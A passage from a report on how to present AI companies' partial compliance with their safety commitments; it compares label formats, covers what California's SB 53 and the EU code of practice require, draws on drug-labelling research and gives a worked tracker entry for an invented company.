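The form explicitly allows partial answers in a few places. In the question about telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, companies can add whether a measure is planned, in testing or limited to certain products. The list of controls for AI agents includes the option "not currently implemented". The OECD could easily add both options to every question.

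Companies attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD may remove a company from its list if it finds that the company gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. That discourages outright lies, but a tick based on a single small trial would be hard to challenge because it is true.

### Single labels and percentages

A single label is the quickest format to read and the only one short enough for a headline, but it contains none of the information a reader would need to correct it. A company that assigns its own labels can game them by choosing the rule for assigning them after seeing how much work it has finished.

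Percentages show some of the differences in degree that "partial" hides, but they also let a company raise its score with little work. On a scale like SaferAI's, a subject that a company addresses partly and with few details earns 25%. Writing a short passage on each of four equally weighted subjects it had ignored would therefore raise a company's average as much as taking one of them from nothing to the highest possible standard. A company might write the four passages in a week but need years to build one process that meets that standard.

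### Component tables with quotations and reasons

Stanford CRFM prints the evidence for its scores in its scoring sheet for Anthropic. The first row covers how the company acquires training data. It shows a point and a passage from the Claude 4 system card that lists public web pages, outside suppliers, paid contractors, users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. A reader who doubts the score can check it against the passage in about a minute.

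Stanford's scores are yes or no, so its table shows which components a company disclosed but not how fully. SaferAI's pairs of scores and explanations also show the degree, but they make the table longer. Few journalists will read a whole table like SaferAI's, but one writing about a single company's testing needs only a few rows.

Once companies know the indicators in a component table, they can game it by adding a sentence to match each one, which the table will then reproduce as evidence. A column showing who confirmed each claim would help readers notice this, since it would show that nobody had confirmed many of the claims.

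### Dated archives

Of these formats, only an archive reliably shows that a promise has changed. The Transparency Hub has archives for each half-year since January 2025, while Anthropic's roadmap archive keeps separate dated versions of each goal. The roadmap's method is better for tracking commitments because, if each half-yearly archive is a single snapshot, it would miss a promise that Anthropic made in January and dropped in May.

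Archives are hard to use because readers have to find the right two versions and compare them line by line. A company can exploit this by making an important change among minor edits, or by summarising it vaguely, as Zhu found companies often did.

### Labels with a required list of gaps

The most promising format for partial compliance pairs a short label with a required statement of everything that is missing. "Partial: no outside review yet" is barely longer than "Partial" and much more useful, because it shows readers what the company has not done. A company can still hide a gap, but only by omitting it from a statement that is supposed to be complete.

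The Future of Life Institute's surveys suggest that asking companies to list missing parts is not enough. In its winter survey, Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies to choose the option that best fitted their current practices, allowed brief explanations with links, and told them they did not have to answer everything. The 2026 survey did require a list of missing parts, but Anthropic and Meta gave none in their published answers.

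Someone has to return incomplete forms. The OECD's staff already check that companies have answered every question, so they could reject a "partial" with an empty box beside it without judging whether the answer is true. A company could then fill the box with something trivial, but this would be harder if the form listed every component in advance and required a status for each.

The other problem is that honest companies may look worse. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* notes that participants strongly objected to ranking the Hiroshima reports because this "could penalise honesty and deter participation". They had an obvious interest in avoiding a ranking, but they were right about the incentive. If one company lists three gaps and another lists none, a tracker should not rank the second higher unless someone has checked that it has none.

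### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its own models internally. It must also comply with that framework and review it at least once a year.

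With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. It can publish these in a system card. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

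The law has no status for "partial" compliance, and none of these duties requires a company to list the parts of its framework that it failed to carry out. The closest requirement is the summary of steps taken, which a company could complete by describing only its successes.

Two other provisions are more useful to a coder. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, although it need not reprint the old wording. If it redacts part of a document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can then tell whether a company redacted a component or never mentioned it, which they often can't do with voluntary reports.

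California's SB 53 was still new in practice at the end of 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treated the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices the state had to make in implementing it. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the state to amend the law to expand its safeguards. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

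### How liability may change the wording

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Whether a false claim is illegal therefore depends partly on which document a company names as its framework. Anthropic's Transparency Hub says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, is its framework for SB 53 and that its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. A false claim to have followed the compliance framework would clearly violate the ban, but a false "Completed" on the voluntary roadmap would probably be illegal only if it misled people about catastrophic risk or how Anthropic manages it. Many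 of the labels that outsiders most want to check may have this weaker legal protection.

Liability could improve these labels. "Completed" is a risky word for a project with an unfinished part, so a cautious lawyer might insist on "completed except for physical security". The ban on misleading statements should help too, because a list of successes that leaves out an important failure can mislead readers even if every item is true.

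But the lawyer might prefer to say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Companies would still have to publish the required summaries for new models, but they could cut back on voluntary material such as roadmaps, blog posts and interviews, where they have sometimes been most candid. They might also replace firm labels with phrases such as "we believe we made substantial progress", which would be hard to prove false.

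The good-faith exemption gives companies less reason to stay silent, but it probably also makes weak labels easier to defend. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators added the exemption while narrowing the bill, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, and bad publicity would probably concern it more.

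Someone would first have to discover the false statement. ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues view the law more favourably, but they also think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. The state has since adopted standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). Auditors could eventually provide the outside confirmation that most labels lack.

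### What the EU code of practice requires

The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models.

Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, which they send to the Commission's AI Office. About once a year they must also assess whether they followed the framework, including any times they did not and why. When they update the framework, they must include a changelog with a version number, a date and an explanation.

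The code doesn't use grades either, but its yearly assessment comes much closer than SB 53 to a required list of gaps. That list goes to a regulator rather than the public, so a European official may know exactly which parts of a framework a company failed to follow when outside trackers don't. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where these are necessary for dealing with the risks, and they may remove sensitive details.

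Companies are probably more honest in the assessments because they are private, so a company can admit a failure without attracting press coverage. The Commission could keep most of that benefit and still help outsiders by publishing how many failures each company had and how many it had fixed.

Fines for wrong answers can also be higher in Europe. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving incorrect or misleading information in response to its requests. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit would be €300 million.

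### Do people read the qualification?

A list of gaps helps little if readers look only at the label. Research on medicines provides some useful evidence, because "approved" is also a one-word status that summarises a long and mixed record.

*Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) reports a randomised trial with 2,944 American adults. Many participants overestimated what approval by the Food and Drug Administration means. Thirty-nine percent believed the agency approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

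Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to prevent heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol. Some saw a brief explanation that lower cholesterol does not always lead to better health. Of those who saw it, 71% chose the drug shown to prevent heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who did not. For two heartburn drugs, a similar note about the unknown risks of new medicines raised the share choosing the older drug from 34% to 53%. Adding direct advice on what to ask for made no further difference.

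So a short qualification can change some people's choices, but even with the note, 47% did not choose the older heartburn drug. The effect might be smaller for AI safety labels, because survey participants are probably more attentive than someone skimming a table of letter grades.

Layout also matters. In a trial reported in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*, Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) gave 231 adults real advertisements for two heartburn drugs. One group saw the usual page of fine print, and the other saw a table of benefits and side effects instead. The more effective drug was chosen by 68% of those who saw the table, compared with 31% of those who saw the fine print.

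Presenting the same kind of information in a better format made a large difference, which is a good argument for component tables. Neither trial tested coloured ratings or letter grades, which may distract readers from nearby text more than the word "approved" does. Until someone tests this with AI trackers, the safest choice is to put the main gap in the label itself, where readers can't skip it and journalists are more likely to copy it.

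### A worked entry

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, made this promise on January 12, 2026: "Before we release any major model this year, an outside group will test its hacking abilities for at least three weeks. We will publish the findings within 30 days of release. We will hold back any model that the group considers too dangerous." Larkfield released Model A on March 10 and Model B on September 8. On December 1, a tracker might publish the following:

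| Component | Status | What happened | Evidence | Confirmed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test before each release | Met | The group tested A from February 10 to March 5 and B from August 20 to September 1 | Two test reports | The testing group |
| At least three weeks of testing | Partial | 24 days for A, 13 days for B | Two test reports | The testing group |
| Findings out within 30 days | Partial | A on April 2, on time; B on October 30, 22 days late | Dated web pages | The tracker |
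| Dangerous models held back | Not triggered | Larkfield reports no objection from the group | Company statement | Nobody |

The rest of the entry records how the tracker reached its overall label:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall label | Partial: testing of Model B was eight days too short, and its findings were late |
| Rule | "Met" only if Larkfield fully met every component that applied |
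| Change history | On August 14, Larkfield replaced "at least three weeks" with "adequate time"; these labels use the January wording |
| Judged by | Two coders working separately, who agreed on three of four components; a third settled the label for publishing the findings |
| Company's reply | Thirteen days were enough because Model B was similar to Model A |
| Next check | January 15, 2027, after the promise has run its course |

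The dates show that Larkfield loosened the three-week rule six days before the testers began work on Model B, which the statuses alone would not show. Larkfield may have had a good reason, and its reply is printed in full, but under the new wording a coder could hardly have called 13 days a shortfall.

The "not triggered" status prevents companies from earning credit for commitments that never applied (vacuous credit). With half credit for partial fulfilment, Larkfield scores 67% on the three components that applied. Counting the fourth as met would raise its score to 75%, even though Larkfield never had to hold anything back.

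Entries like this take time. A tracker covering sixteen companies with eight components each would need 128 rows, and someone would have to keep them up to date. It could start with the most important components and mark the others as unrated. Larkfield could still deceive readers about the last component, but they can see from the final column that the only evidence for it is the company's own word.
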